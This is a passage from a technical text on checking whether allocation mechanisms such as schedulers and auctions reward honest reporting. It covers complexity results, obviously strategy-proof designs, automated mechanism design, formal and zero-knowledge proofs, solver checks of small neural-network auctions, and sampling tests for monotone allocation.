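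If the clause $(\lnot x \lor \lnot z)$ is added to the formula, no combination satisfies all four clauses, so the lie never benefits the agent and the mechanism is incentive compatible. To certify this, the auditor must prove that the formula cannot be true. With three variables, eight trials are enough, but with 300 there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations, and no short proof is known in general. The translation adds only a few logic gates to the formula, so a fast honesty check for all circuits would also decide satisfiability quickly.

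The check is hard even though the mechanism is simple. Each agent has two possible reports, there are two outcomes, and only one agent has anything at stake. Deciding whether the mechanism is ε-incentive compatible at every profile is just as hard for any ε below 1, because the lie gains either nothing or the full value of the hour. Averaging the gain over the other agents' types helps. If all types are equally likely and only one combination in $2^{300}$ makes lying beneficial, the fourth agent's average gain from lying is negligible, and the mechanism passes the ex-interim test at any realistic ε.

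A profitable lie proves that the rules reward dishonesty unless the operator can dispute the payoffs, but a long search that finds no such lie proves little by itself. The task is even harder for an auditor who can only run the mechanism. *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026) shows that detecting a single violation among $n$ bidders with two possible bids each can take on the order of $2^n$ queries. The agents may have as much trouble finding the lie as the auditor does. Some restricted kinds of rule are easier to check. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (Brânzei and Procaccia, 2014) shows how to check decision trees for choosing a facility's location in polynomial time.

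The problem is harder for arbitrary programs. Brânzei and Procaccia remark that checking honesty from a mechanism's specification can even be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Suppose an agent may report any whole number $m$. The scheduler then runs some other program for $m$ steps and grants the agent a free hour if the program finishes in that time. If the program never finishes, no report earns an hour, so lying gains nothing. If it finishes after a million steps, an agent whose true number is 5 gains by reporting two million. Deciding whether this scheduler rewards lying therefore means deciding whether the program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

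The example needs an unlimited range of reports. With 11 possible reports per agent and code that always finishes, the question is decidable in principle because the auditor could check every inequality, but checking all $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ of them is impractical.

### Honesty that an agent can recognise

A mechanism can make honesty optimal without making this easy to see. In the sealed second-price auction, a bidder with value 10 who considers bidding 8 has to compare the two bids against each possible highest rival bid to see that bidding 10 is never worse. A bidder who instead compares the worst result of bidding 10 (a gain of 0) with the best result of bidding 8 (a gain of 10, if nobody else bids) might bid 8.

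An ascending clock auction sells the same hour to the same bidder at essentially the same price. The price rises from zero, each bidder decides at every step whether to stay or leave, and the last bidder remaining pays the price at which its final rival dropped out. At any price below 10, the honest plan of staying until 10 gives the bidder at worst 0, while leaving gives exactly 0. Once the price reaches 10, leaving gives 0 and staying gives at most 0. So at every step, the worst result of the honest plan is at least as good as the best result of departing from it.

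A mechanism with this property is obviously strategy-proof. For ordinary honesty at every profile, the auditor compares the truth and the lie against the same reports by the others. For obvious strategy-proofness, Golowich and Li require that at every point where an agent of type $\theta_i$ could start to imitate another type $\hat\theta_i$,

$$u_i(\theta_i, \theta_i, \theta_{-i}) \;\ge\; u_i(\theta_i, \hat\theta_i, \theta'_{-i}) \quad\text{for all } \theta_{-i}, \theta'_{-i} \text{ still possible at that point.}$$

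This requirement is much stronger because the others' types may differ between the two sides, and it depends on the order of the mechanism's questions.

Some evidence suggests that this matters for AI agents. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had four language models bid in both formats, with values drawn from 0 to 49 dollars. All four bid below their values on average, but by less in the clock auction. The average shortfall was 0.5 dollars in the sealed auction and 0.1 in the clock auction for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 1.6 and 1.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 3.3 and 0.5 for GPT-4o, and 5.3 and 0.3 for Gemma 3 27B. In the sealed auction, the plan the models wrote down most often was to bid just below their value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but not in this one. So agents may misreport even where a proof shows that they gain nothing by it.

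It is less clear that obvious strategy-proofness made the difference. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) reports that in experiments with people, displaying a rising clock while keeping the sealed-bid rules removes about half of the gap between the two formats, even though that version is not obviously strategy-proof. Zhu and colleagues also cut the models' average error from 3.20 to 1.95 dollars without changing the format, by adding a short note telling the models that their bid decides whether they win, not what they pay. All four models are now old, and in a further test, more capable ones already bid close to their true values, which left little to improve.

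Golowich and Li mention another reason to want obviously strategy-proof mechanisms, which applies however well the agents reason: they require less trust in the operator. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, an operator who sees a bid of 10 could invent a rival bid of 9.99. This in effect makes it a first-price auction, where bidding honestly is no longer the best strategy. In the clock auction, an invented rival can still push up the price, but staying in while the price is below one's value remains at least as good as leaving. This difference should matter to an auditor who has checked the code but can't be sure that the operator will run it as written.

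A choice rule assigns an outcome to each profile of true types, and several procedures can implement the same rule, as the sealed and clock auctions do. Golowich and Li prove that deciding whether a rule has an obviously strategy-proof procedure is in P when the input is a payoff table, even though the number of possible procedures grows exponentially with the number of types. Their algorithm starts with every profile possible and searches for a question to one agent whose honest answer is obviously best. It adds this question to the procedure, splits the remaining profiles according to the answer, and repeats the search in each part. If it finds no such question while several profiles remain, no obviously strategy-proof procedure exists. The algorithm never needs to backtrack, because an honest answer that is obviously best remains so when fewer types are possible, so adding one question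 cannot rule out another. The running time is at most proportional to the size of the table times the total number of types, or about 1.4 million steps for the three-agent scheduler.

When the rules are given as circuits, the existence question is coNP-complete, the same as for ordinary honesty. A "no" answer has a short proof, which is a set of profiles at which the algorithm gets stuck. The hardness proof uses the perverse scheduler, where only the fourth agent has anything at stake. The procedure can question the other three first, and once it has their answers, honesty is obviously best for the fourth agent if and only if no lie would benefit that agent. Asking for simpler incentives therefore doesn't move the problem into a harder class, but it doesn't make large systems easier to audit either.

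### Searching for honest rules by computer

An operator could have a computer search for rules that give agents no incentive to lie, instead of checking rules that somebody has written. This search is called automated mechanism design. The input lists the possible outcomes, each agent's types and their probabilities, and what each outcome is worth to each type. The output is a rule that maximizes some objective, such as the agents' total payoff, while satisfying the honesty inequalities.

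*Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) showed how hard this search is. It considered only honest rules, under which no agent gains by lying. This excludes no achievable outcomes because, by the revelation principle, an honest rule can reproduce the outcomes of any rule that agents manipulate. A designer can put a layer of software in front of the manipulated rule. The agents tell the layer the truth, and the layer submits the lies they would have told. Nobody gains by lying to the layer, and every outcome is the same as before. An auditor should find this slightly unsettling, since the new system passes the honesty check without treating anyone better than the old one did.

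When the rule must be deterministic, so that each profile leads to one definite outcome, and the operator cannot use payments, Conitzer and Sandholm prove that deciding whether any honest rule reaches a given average total payoff is NP-complete, even with two agents. This holds whether honesty must be optimal at every profile or only on average over the other agent's types. The problem is in NP because a rule written out as a table can be checked efficiently. Finding the table is hard because its entries constrain one another. In the proof for the every-profile case, the rule can give high or low payoffs when both agents report matching types. For certain pairs of types, giving high payoffs at both would give one agent a reason to copy the other's report. Choosing where to give high payoffs then amounts to finding a large set of points in a network with no two directly connected, which is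 a standard NP-complete problem.

Payments can make the search easy. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, points out that if agents can pay and the operator may keep the money, the classical Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism solves the problem. It picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each agent for the loss its presence causes the others. The second-price auction is the special case with one item for sale. A scheduler that charges credits could use this mechanism if the agents value the credits. But if the payments must add up to zero, so that the credits go back to the agents, Conitzer lists it as an open question whether a polynomial-time method exists for deterministic rules, even for two agents.

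Allowing the rule to toss coins also makes the search easier, and it sometimes gives better rules. In an example from Conitzer and Sandholm, agent 1 is equally likely to be of type A or type B, agent 2 has only one type, and there are three outcomes with these payoffs:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, type A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1, type B | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

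If agent 1 were sure to be honest, the operator would choose outcome 3 for type A and outcome 1 for type B, for an average total of 6. But type A would then claim to be type B and get 1 instead of 0. The best deterministic rule that gives agent 1 no reason to lie chooses outcome 2 for type A, and the average total drops to 5. A randomised rule can choose outcome 2 or 3 with equal probability when agent 1 reports A. Type A then expects 1 whether it lies or tells the truth, so it has no reason to lie, and the average total rises to 5.5.

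With randomisation, the unknowns are the probabilities $p(o \mid \theta_1, \theta_2)$ of choosing outcome $o$ at each profile. Writing $u_1(\theta_1, o)$ for what outcome $o$ is worth to agent 1, honesty at every profile requires

$$\sum_o p(o \mid \theta_1, \theta_2)\, u_1(\theta_1, o) \;\ge\; \sum_o p(o \mid \hat\theta_1, \theta_2)\, u_1(\theta_1, o)$$

for all $\theta_1$, $\hat\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, with a matching condition for agent 2. These inequalities and the average total payoff are all linear in the probabilities, so the search is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve in polynomial time. A deterministic rule would need every probability to be exactly 0 or 1, and it is this restriction that makes the search hard.

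Honesty is optimal here only on average over the coin toss. Loiseau, Mauras and Xu (2026), in *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence*, warn that an agent with access to the mechanism's internal randomness may do better by lying. A type-A agent that could predict the coin would lie whenever it was about to get outcome 3. Software agents might manage this if the scheduler used a weak random number generator or leaked its seed. A safer design picks at random from a set of deterministic rules under which lying never helps. On average, though, this does no better than the best rule in the set, so the total in the example would fall back to 5. Conitzer also notes that in many real applications nobody would accept a randomised rule.

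The linear program, too, is small only when there are few agents. For two agents with 11 reports each and five outcomes, it has 605 unknowns and 2,420 honesty inequalities. For 20 agents, it has about $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ unknowns and the same $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ honesty inequalities that made the brute-force check infeasible. The program needs a probability for each outcome at every profile of reports, and the number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of agents. "Polynomial time" in this result therefore means polynomial for a fixed number of agents.

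Loiseau and colleagues show that, in auctions where one agent's value depends on what another agent knows, an operator cannot always avoid the full table by working out only the outcome for the profile that the agents actually report. In their example, Alice would pay 100 for a house in good condition and 1 for a house in bad condition, but only Bob knows the condition, and he values the house at 10 either way. In a second-price auction, Bob can win a good house by reporting that it is bad. For auctions of this kind with $n$ agents and $k$ possible reports each, finding the outcome at a single profile can require looking up on the order of $k^n$ values, if the outcome has to come from a rule that guarantees a certain quality and gives no agent a reason to lie. This bound holds whether or not P equals NP. To prevent lying, the rule's outcome at each profile has to be consistent with its outcomes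 at every profile that one lie could produce. These constraints chain together, so an extreme value at a profile that never occurs can determine who has to win at the reported one.

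## Getting a proof of the incentives

Checking whether honesty is in an agent's interest is coNP-complete when the rules can be arbitrary code. Operators rarely write such rules, though, and one who wants to pass an audit can make the auditor's job easier by writing the rules in a format that a computer can check quickly, or by supplying a proof with them. Cryptography also lets an operator prove something about the rules while keeping them secret. If the rules are a small neural network, a solver can sometimes find the proof.

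### Rules in a format that is easy to check

Brânzei and Procaccia study verifiably truthful mechanisms, which are rules under which no agent can gain by lying and anyone can confirm this in polynomial time. They test the idea on the problem of choosing a point on a line. For example, suppose three agents that share a cluster must agree on a time for nightly maintenance. Each reports the time it prefers, and its loss is the distance between the chosen time and its true preference. There are no payments.

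Averaging the times that agents report rewards lying. If three agents prefer 0, 0 and 30 minutes past midnight, honest reports give an average of 10 past, but the third agent can move it to 30 past by reporting 90. Using the median removes this incentive, because an agent can shift the median only by reporting a time on the opposite side of it from the time the agent wants, which moves the median further from that time.

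Brânzei and Procaccia require the rule to be a decision tree. Each branching point compares two reports, and each leaf sets the time to a fixed weighted average of the reports. The averaging rule is a single leaf, and the median of three agents' reports takes six leaves.

The checking algorithm goes through every agent $k$ and every pair of leaves $L$ and $L'$. It asks whether there are true preferences $x$ that lead to $L$, and a lie $x'_k$ that leads to $L'$ instead, such that the lie reduces the agent's cost:

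$$|x_k - y_L(x)| - |x_k - y_{L'}(x'_k, x_{-k})| \ge 1,$$

where $y_L$ is the time chosen at leaf $L$. Requiring a gain of at least 1 misses nothing, because multiplying all the times by 100 turns a gain of 0.01 into a gain of 1 and leaves every comparison in the tree unchanged. Once the algorithm fixes whether each chosen time is before or after the agent's preference, every condition is linear, and the question becomes a small linear program. The median of three agents requires 432 of these programs (three agents, 36 pairs of leaves and four combinations of before and after), with four unknowns each. If none has a solution, honesty is optimal at every one of the infinitely many profiles.

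The work grows with the square of the number of leaves, and no correct method can skip a leaf. If every leaf of a tree returns agent 1's report, no agent gains by lying. But if a checker left one of those leaves unread, someone could replace it with the average of all reports, which rewards lying, and the checker would still pass the tree.

So the tree has to be small, and this makes the outcomes worse. The median minimises the agents' total distance from the chosen time, but a tree cannot identify it without consulting every agent. With 101 agents, every path needs at least 50 comparisons, so the tree has at least $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, leaves. Brânzei and Procaccia prove that, for $n$ agents, any deterministic tree of polynomial size in which no agent gains by lying can produce a total distance on the order of $n/\log n$ times the minimum. A small tree must have a short path, and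 on that path the rule compares only about $\log n$ agents, so it can choose a time that suits a few agents but is far from what all the others want. They also construct a tree that does no worse than this, but its size can grow as $n^6$. For 101 agents that is about a trillion, and the algorithm would have to examine pairs of leaves, which is impractical even though the tree's size is polynomial.

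Randomisation recovers almost all of the loss. Obeying an agent picked at random keeps the expected total below twice the minimum, and for any small $\epsilon$ some randomised tree of polynomial size comes within a factor of $1 + \epsilon$ of the minimum. These rules are lotteries over deterministic trees that are each honest, so the auditor can check the trees one at a time. Brânzei and Procaccia know of no efficient check for rules that are honest only on average over the coin tosses, and they suspect that none exists. If the aim is to limit the largest distance any agent suffers, a rule that is honest only on average can guarantee 1.5 times the minimum, while lotteries over honest trees can do no better than twice the minimum, which always obeying agent 1 also achieves.

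The discussion so far covers only a single number on a line. The 20-agent scheduler charges credits and divides computing time, so its operator would need a different format, an algorithm to check schedulers written in it, and some evidence that good schedulers fit the format. Brânzei and Procaccia raise the same question about auctions of several items and leave it open.

### A proof that a computer can check

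An operator who doesn't want to restrict its rules can supply a formal proof, in which a program can check every step. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design*, accept that finding such a proof may require a person's help and take an unpredictable amount of time. The designer only has to find it once, and then anyone can check it in polynomial time without understanding it. Some honest mechanisms may have no short proof, but a designer who knows that a mechanism is honest usually knows why, and that reason can be turned into a proof.

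Barthe and colleagues treat honesty as a claim about two runs of a program that computes one agent's payoff. The agent reports its true type in the first run and can report anything in the second. The mechanism is incentive compatible if the payoff in the first run is always at least as high as in the second.

Their main example is a mechanism that Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian published in 2011, called replica-surrogate matching. It takes any algorithm that turns reports into outcomes, with no thought for incentives, and adds a layer that makes honesty optimal on average over the other agents' types. The layer needs to know the probability distribution of types, and it handles each agent's report as follows:

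1. It draws some imaginary agents, called replicas, from the distribution and puts the real agent's report among them in a random position.
2. It draws an equal number of substitute reports, called surrogates, from the same distribution.
3. It works out what each surrogate would be worth to each replica, meaning the average value of the outcome if the algorithm received that surrogate as the agent's report.
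4. It matches replicas to surrogates with the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, so each replica pays for what its presence costs the others.
5. It passes the real agent's surrogate to the algorithm in place of the report, and the agent pays the charge.

Suppose a scheduling algorithm gives an average of one hour to an agent that reports urgency 2 and five hours to one that reports 9. Each hour is worth as many credits to an agent as its true urgency, so without payments, everyone would exaggerate. An agent with urgency 3 reports honestly, and the layer draws one other replica, with urgency 8, and the surrogates 2 and 9. The surrogates are worth 3 and 15 credits to the agent, and 8 and 40 to the other replica. The best matching gives surrogate 2 to the agent and 9 to the replica, for a total of 43. The agent gets an hour worth 3 credits and pays nothing, because the replica would have had surrogate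 9 anyway. If the agent had claimed urgency 10, it would have received surrogate 9 and paid 32 credits, because the replica's value would have fallen from 40 to 8. Five hours are worth only 15 credits to the agent, so it would have lost 17 credits by lying instead of gaining 3.

The proof that this works in general relies on honesty being optimal in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, given the values in step 3, and on those values being correct. They are correct only if the algorithm's other inputs follow the known distribution. Those inputs are also surrogates, so the layer must preserve the distribution. It does, because an honest agent's type comes from the same distribution as the replicas, and its position among them is random. Each surrogate goes to exactly one replica, so the agent's surrogate is in effect a random pick from a set of draws from the distribution.

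Barthe and colleagues wrote the payoff calculation in HOARe², a programming language in which each variable can carry a claim about its values in the two runs. The main claims were that the true type is the same in both runs, that the report equals the true type in the first, and that the payoff is at least as high in the first. The software turned the claims into logical formulas and passed them to automatic solvers, which proved all but three. Barthe and colleagues proved two routine ones by hand in Coq, a general proof assistant. They proved the third, that the layer preserves the distribution, in EasyCrypt, a tool for proving that two programs are equivalent. They rewrote the layer's code in small steps, first moving the choice of the agent's position to after the matching, until it became a program that just draws one type from the distribution.

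This one proof covers every algorithm an operator might put under the layer, with any number of agents and even infinitely many types. A brute-force check of the 20-agent scheduler, even if feasible, would not prove anything about a scheduler with 21 agents.

The auditor still has to check exactly what the theorem states. It assumes that types are independent draws from a known distribution and that the other agents are honest, so it does not apply if several agents come from one supplier and their jobs become urgent together. It also covers an idealised version of the scheduler that uses exact average values, and a scheduler that estimated them from samples would need a further argument. The tool takes some mathematical facts as axioms, and the proof does not show that the operator's production code matches the HOARe² program.

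Barthe and colleagues spent most of their time on the last few claims, and they conclude that the difficulty depends more on how complicated the proof is than on how complicated the mechanism is. Their tools are ten years old, so their experience is a poor guide to how much work such a proof would take now. They also hoped that certificates would persuade participants to be honest. They cite a system for matching psychology students to graduate programmes in Israel, in which nearly 20 per cent of applicants clearly misstated their preferences even though honesty was optimal. A software agent could run the proof checker before deciding what to report, though few human applicants would.

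### Proving the incentives of secret rules

Supplying a proof normally means disclosing the rules, which the operator may not want to do. For example, a price rule can reveal the operator's costs. The operator could leave the rules with a trusted third party, but that party might leak them. The poet Goethe once left a secret minimum price for a work with his lawyer, who leaked it to the publisher. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) retells this story and shows how to do without the third party.

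Their protocol, in the version of June 2026, combines two cryptographic tools. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it fixes a message without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The designer commits to a complete description of the mechanism, which could be the code of a Python function, so it cannot leave any part to be decided later. The protocol has seven steps:

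1. A public source announces random bits, which the cryptography needs.
2. The designer publishes the commitment, together with a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden description is of a mechanism that finishes within a stated time, never rewards a lie at any profile, and never leaves an honest agent worse off for taking part.
3. Each agent checks this proof.
4. The agents publicly report their types.
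5. The public source announces more random bits, for any coin tosses in the mechanism.
6. The designer announces the outcome, with a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden description produces it from those reports and those bits.
7. Each agent checks the second proof.

When the mechanism uses coin tosses, "never rewards a lie" means that lying never raises an agent's average payoff over the possible tosses. Agents cannot exploit this by predicting the results, because the mechanism tosses the coins only after the reports are in.

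An example from Canetti and colleagues shows what the designer has to prove. An operator sells an hour of computing with two secret prices, $s_1$ for a half chance of getting the hour and $s_2$ for the other half. An agent reports its value $v$. If $v/2$ is below $s_1$, it gets nothing. If $v/2$ is at least $s_1$ but below $s_2$, it pays $s_1$ and gets the hour with probability one half. Otherwise it pays $s_1 + s_2$ and gets the hour for certain.

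This mechanism is incentive compatible exactly when $s_1 \le s_2$. If $s_1 = 4$ and $s_2 = 2$, an agent that values the hour at 7 gets nothing by reporting honestly, because half of 7 is less than 4. By claiming 8, it would get the hour for 6 and gain 1. If $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 4$, the honest agent pays 2 for a half chance at the hour and gains 1.5 on average, while claiming 8 would gain it only 1. So the operator has to prove that the hidden number $s_1$ is no larger than the hidden number $s_2$.

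To do this, the operator writes both prices in binary and commits to each bit separately. Everyone knows two numbers, $g$ and $h$, drawn at random from a suitable set. To commit to a bit, the operator picks a secret random exponent $\rho$ and publishes $g^\rho$ for a 0 or $h^\rho$ for a 1, each reduced modulo a very large prime. Either result looks like a random number. The operator can later open the commitment by revealing $\rho$, but cannot open it as both a 0 and a 1 unless it can find the power of $g$ that equals $h$. Finding that power is the discrete logarithm problem, for which nobody knows a fast method on ordinary computers.

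The first price is no larger than the second if every binary position meets at least one of three conditions: the first price has a 0 there, the second has a 1 there, or at some earlier position the first has a 0 and the second has a 1. With prices 2 and 4, written 010 and 100, the middle position meets only the third. For each position, the operator proves that it knows the secret exponents that establish at least one condition, without revealing which. The agents learn that the mechanism is honest and nothing more about the prices. The same technique works for any calculation that can be broken into bits, so it extends to whole programs.

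Canetti and colleagues prove that protocols of this kind exist for every mechanism, with guarantees that depend on two numbers the parties choose. $B$ is the most computing an attacker can do, and $\varepsilon$ is the probability that a guarantee fails (unrelated to the $\varepsilon$ in ε-incentive compatibility). A designer that follows the protocol always passes both checks. If a cheating designer passes both, then except with probability $\varepsilon$ the outcome comes from an honest mechanism that was fixed before anyone reported. When two honest mechanisms would have given the same outcome, agents trying to work out which one is in the envelope do almost no better than guessing. The extra work for everyone who follows the protocol grows more slowly than any power of $B$ or of $1/\varepsilon$. The simple pricing examples could run on a smartwatch, but the general theorem does not establish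 how many minutes a proof about a real scheduler would take.

The guarantees also require that certain problems are hard, such as the one behind RSA encryption. These assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP, and the refutations of October 2026 showed that widely held hardness assumptions can fail. A quantum computer would break the discrete-logarithm version. An operator that could solve the underlying problem could pass the checks with a mechanism that rewards lying.

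A more practical limit is that the designer needs an ordinary proof of honesty before it can produce a zero-knowledge one, because the protocol does not help the designer find the proof it hides. Canetti and colleagues do not see this as a serious restriction, since a designer who knows that a property holds should be able to prove it. This argument is less convincing for rules produced by a training run.

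The designer could also prove properties other than individual honesty, such as that no group of agents gains by lying together, which would address one form of collusion, or that the mechanism obeys a regulation, if someone can state the regulation precisely. Canetti and colleagues exclude cases where a person must inspect the mechanism itself, for example to judge whether it respects the spirit of a law. An auditor who accepts a zero-knowledge proof therefore gives up the chance to notice a problem that nobody thought to formalise. The proof also takes the agents' payoff functions as given and does not show that every report came from a real agent, so an operator could still enter a false bid under another name.

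### Rules that are neural networks

When the rules are the weights of a trained network, there may be no designer's argument to formalise. The best-known example is RegretNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced in 2019. One network chooses the winner of an auction and another sets the payments. Training rewards revenue and penalises regret, which here means the most an agent could gain by misreporting. It made the average regret small but not zero. In 2020, Curry and colleagues were the first to use an exact solver to check whether such networks make honest reporting the best strategy.

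In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, Guo, Liu and Conitzer (October 2026) used a solver to obtain auctions that never reward lying. They study the sale of one item to bidders whose values are correlated, so one bidder's bid gives information about what the item is worth to another. With three or more bidders, even approximating the most profitable honest deterministic auction is NP-hard. Their method still guarantees honesty, but it gives up any guarantee about revenue.

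When an auction sells a single item, the auditor only has to check that the network picks winners monotonically, which means that a winner who raises its bid while the others keep theirs still wins. If the network does this, the auction can charge the winner the lowest bid with which it would have won, and honest bidding is then optimal for the same reason as in a second-price auction.

Guo and colleagues use a network with two hidden layers of 20 nodes each and one output for each bidder, plus one for not selling. The highest output wins. For five bidders, the network has 666 parameters. Each hidden node computes a weighted sum and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it is not. Once it is settled which nodes are "on", the whole network is a linear function of the bids. This lets a solver for mixed-integer programs (optimisation problems in which some unknowns must be whole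 numbers) represent the network exactly, with a 0-or-1 variable for each node. For every bidder $i$ and every other result $j$, the solver looks for the worst violation:

$$\max\; b_i' - b_i \quad\text{such that } i \text{ wins at } (b_i, b_{-i}) \text{ and } j \text{ wins at } (b_i', b_{-i}), \text{ with } b_i \le b_i'.$$

With five bidders there are 25 such problems. If none of them has a solution above zero, the network is monotone for every combination of bids, including fractional ones. Each problem contains two copies of the network, so it has 80 on-or-off variables, which allow about $10^{24}$ patterns. Solvers can rule out huge groups of patterns at once, but the work can still grow exponentially with the number of nodes, so the networks have to be tiny.

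In most of the experiments the network passed without repair. With two bidders, one training run was enough for every distribution except two that Guo and colleagues designed to be difficult. With three to five bidders, at least six runs in ten passed. When a network fails, the solver returns the bids at which a higher offer turns a winner into a loser. Guo and colleagues add a penalty for these counterexamples and continue training, which sometimes removes the violations.

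If violations remain, a second repair always removes them. After the bids are in, the solver finds the highest bid at which the apparent winner would have lost, given the other bids, and raises the winner's price to at least that level. A bidder whose bid is below the new price no longer wins. Every bid above the price now wins, so monotonicity holds whatever the network outputs, but the solver becomes part of the mechanism and has to run at each sale. On the two difficult distributions, where values range from 0 to 1, the two repairs raised the best average revenue in 100 runs from 0.435 to 0.444 on one and from 0.452 to 0.463 on the other.

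Requiring exact honesty cost little revenue in these tests. With five bidders, the auctions earned on average 0.87 per cent less than an upper limit that honest auctions generally cannot reach, while a second-price auction with the best minimum price earned 2.4 per cent less.

Guo and colleagues also trained a version of RegretNet that their solver could check. Its two hidden layers have 50 nodes each, which gives the network that picks the winner 3,156 parameters for five bidders. During training, the penalty increased whenever a bidder's average regret exceeded 0.0001. Meeting that tolerance alone would be weak evidence of honesty, because a bidder could still gain a lot by lying at rare profiles. After training, Guo and colleagues discarded the payment network, derived the prices from the choice of winner, and had the solver check for exact monotonicity. All ten five-bidder auctions passed,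 and each check took between 21 and 100 minutes.

They propose using the method more widely, by training a small network to imitate an existing mechanism and then verifying the network. Their own results show why this is an unconvincing way to audit the existing mechanism. The rule that their networks imitated was usually not monotone, and the networks passed verification because they were too small to copy its violations. A certificate for the imitation is useful to an operator willing to deploy the imitation, but it is not reliable evidence about the original.

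These networks are also much smaller than language models. A language model with ten billion parameters would be about three million times the size of the network that took up to 100 minutes to check. Language models also multiply internal values together and use exponentials, which the on-or-off encoding cannot represent exactly. Even with a far faster solver, someone would have to specify a property to check, and "raising the bid never loses the item" has no obvious counterpart when the report is a paragraph of text rather than a bid.

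An operator could use a language model only to turn each agent's text into a number and leave the decision to a small verified network. The proof would then show that no agent gains by having a false number entered for it, provided its payoff depends on the number in the way the proof assumes. The proof would not cover the language model's conversion of text into numbers.

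## Testing a mechanism with queries and samples

Proof checkers and solvers need a description of the rules, so an auditor with only query access has to run the mechanism on some inputs and infer what it would do on the rest. For the 20-agent scheduler, a query means entering 20 urgency reports and seeing how many hours each agent gets and how many credits it pays. Proving that honesty is optimal at every profile could take nearly every possible query. A few thousand queries are enough for a weaker conclusion about how the scheduler allots time, and about two million to estimate agents' average gain from lying.

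### Honesty and monotone allocation

Milionis and Pires build their tests on a lemma that the economist Roger Myerson published in 1981. Suppose agent $i$ values each hour of computing at $v_i$ credits, and its report gets it $x_i$ hours for $p_i$ credits, so its payoff is $v_i x_i - p_i$. By this lemma, payments that make honesty optimal at every profile exist if and only if the allocation is monotone. As with the single-item auction networks, monotone means that an agent never gets less by raising its report while the others keep theirs.

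One direction has a short proof. Fix the others' reports and take two possible values, $v$ and $v'$. If an agent with either value does at least as well by telling the truth as by claiming the other value, then

$$v\,x(v) - p(v) \ge v\,x(v') - p(v') \quad\text{and}\quad v'x(v') - p(v') \ge v'x(v) - p(v).$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves $(v - v')(x(v) - x(v')) \ge 0$, so the higher value gets at least as many hours.

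For the other direction, the scheduler has to base the charge for each extra hour on the lowest report at which the agent gets that hour. Suppose, given the others' reports, an agent gets no time if it reports 0 to 3, one hour if it reports 4 to 7, and three hours if it reports 8 to 10. The scheduler can charge 4 credits for the first hour and 8 for each of the next two, or 20 in total. An agent with urgency 6, which values an hour at 6 credits, would gain 2 credits by reporting honestly and lose 2 by claiming 9.

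If the scheduler gave no time to agents that report 8 or more, no payments could stop it from rewarding false reports. To keep an agent with urgency 9 from claiming 7, it would have to charge at least 9 credits more for the hour than for no hour. At that price, an agent with urgency 7 would rather claim 9 and get no time.

The condition concerns only an agent's own report. In a scheduler with limited capacity, an agent may well get fewer hours when others raise their reports, which doesn't violate the condition. The lemma also covers only agents whose private information is a single number. If agents report both an urgency and a deadline, checking monotonicity in this form is not enough.

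### Sampling one agent's reports at a time

A single violation could be at any profile, so Milionis and Pires test for something weaker than honesty everywhere. They call an allocation rule ε-far from monotone if making it monotone would require changing the outcome on at least a fraction ε of all profiles. Their tester always accepts a monotone rule and probably rejects one that is ε-far. It may do either with a rule in between. For the scheduler, it repeats these steps:

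1. Pick one agent at random, and random reports for the other 19.
2. Pick a lower and a higher report for that agent.
3. Run the scheduler once with each, keeping the other 19 reports fixed.
4. Reject the scheduler if the agent got more hours with the lower report.

The choice of pairs in step 2 matters, especially when there are many possible reports. Suppose the scheduler gives an hour for reports of 0 to 4 and nothing for 5 to 10. Only one neighbouring pair, 4 and 5, reveals the fault. But if the scheduler mixes up the hours owed to neighbouring reports, the reports in a randomly chosen pair will usually be too far apart to reveal it. The tester therefore draws from a list of neighbouring and more distant pairs. For 11 reports, the list has all 10 neighbouring pairs and 12 of the other 45.

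Milionis and Pires define a line as the 11 profiles that differ only in one agent's report. They prove that if the rule is ε-far from monotone, a random line is on average at least $\varepsilon/n$ from monotone, where $n$ is the number of agents. A pair from the list exposes a faulty line with probability at least the line's distance from monotone divided by $C\log m$, where $m$ is the highest report and $C$ is a constant. Each round therefore catches an ε-far rule with probability at least $\varepsilon/(Cn\log m)$. After $2Cn\log m/\varepsilon$ rounds, the chance of missing it is at most $e^{-2}$, or about 14 per cent. Three times as many rounds would reduce this bound to 0.25 per cent.

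The number of queries is thus $O(n\log m/\varepsilon)$. For 20 agents, reports up to 10 and ε = 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 6,600, using base-2 logarithms. The full count is $4C$ times this, and the proof does not give a value for $C$. If 6,600 queries were enough and each took a second, the test would take less than two hours. The two runs that cause a rejection also serve as its certificate, since anyone can repeat them.

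No tester can do much better as the number of agents grows. Suppose agents report only "urgent" or "not urgent", and each gets an hour exactly when it reports "urgent", except for one agent that gets an hour exactly when it reports "not urgent". This rule is 1/2-far from monotone, yet only two runs that differ only in that agent's report can prove that it isn't monotone. The tester doesn't know which agent it is, so it has to vary most agents' reports one at a time. Milionis and Pires prove that a tester that fixes its queries in advance and never rejects a monotone rule needs at least $2n/3$ queries.

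The proof of the general lower bound spreads the violations thinly over the profiles. It shows that every tester needs on the order of $n/\varepsilon$ queries, up to logarithmic factors, even if it can choose each query based on earlier answers and may sometimes reject a monotone rule by mistake. The bound describes how the number of queries grows, but its explicit constants are so loose that, for 20 agents and ε = 0.01, it does not rule out a test with a single query.

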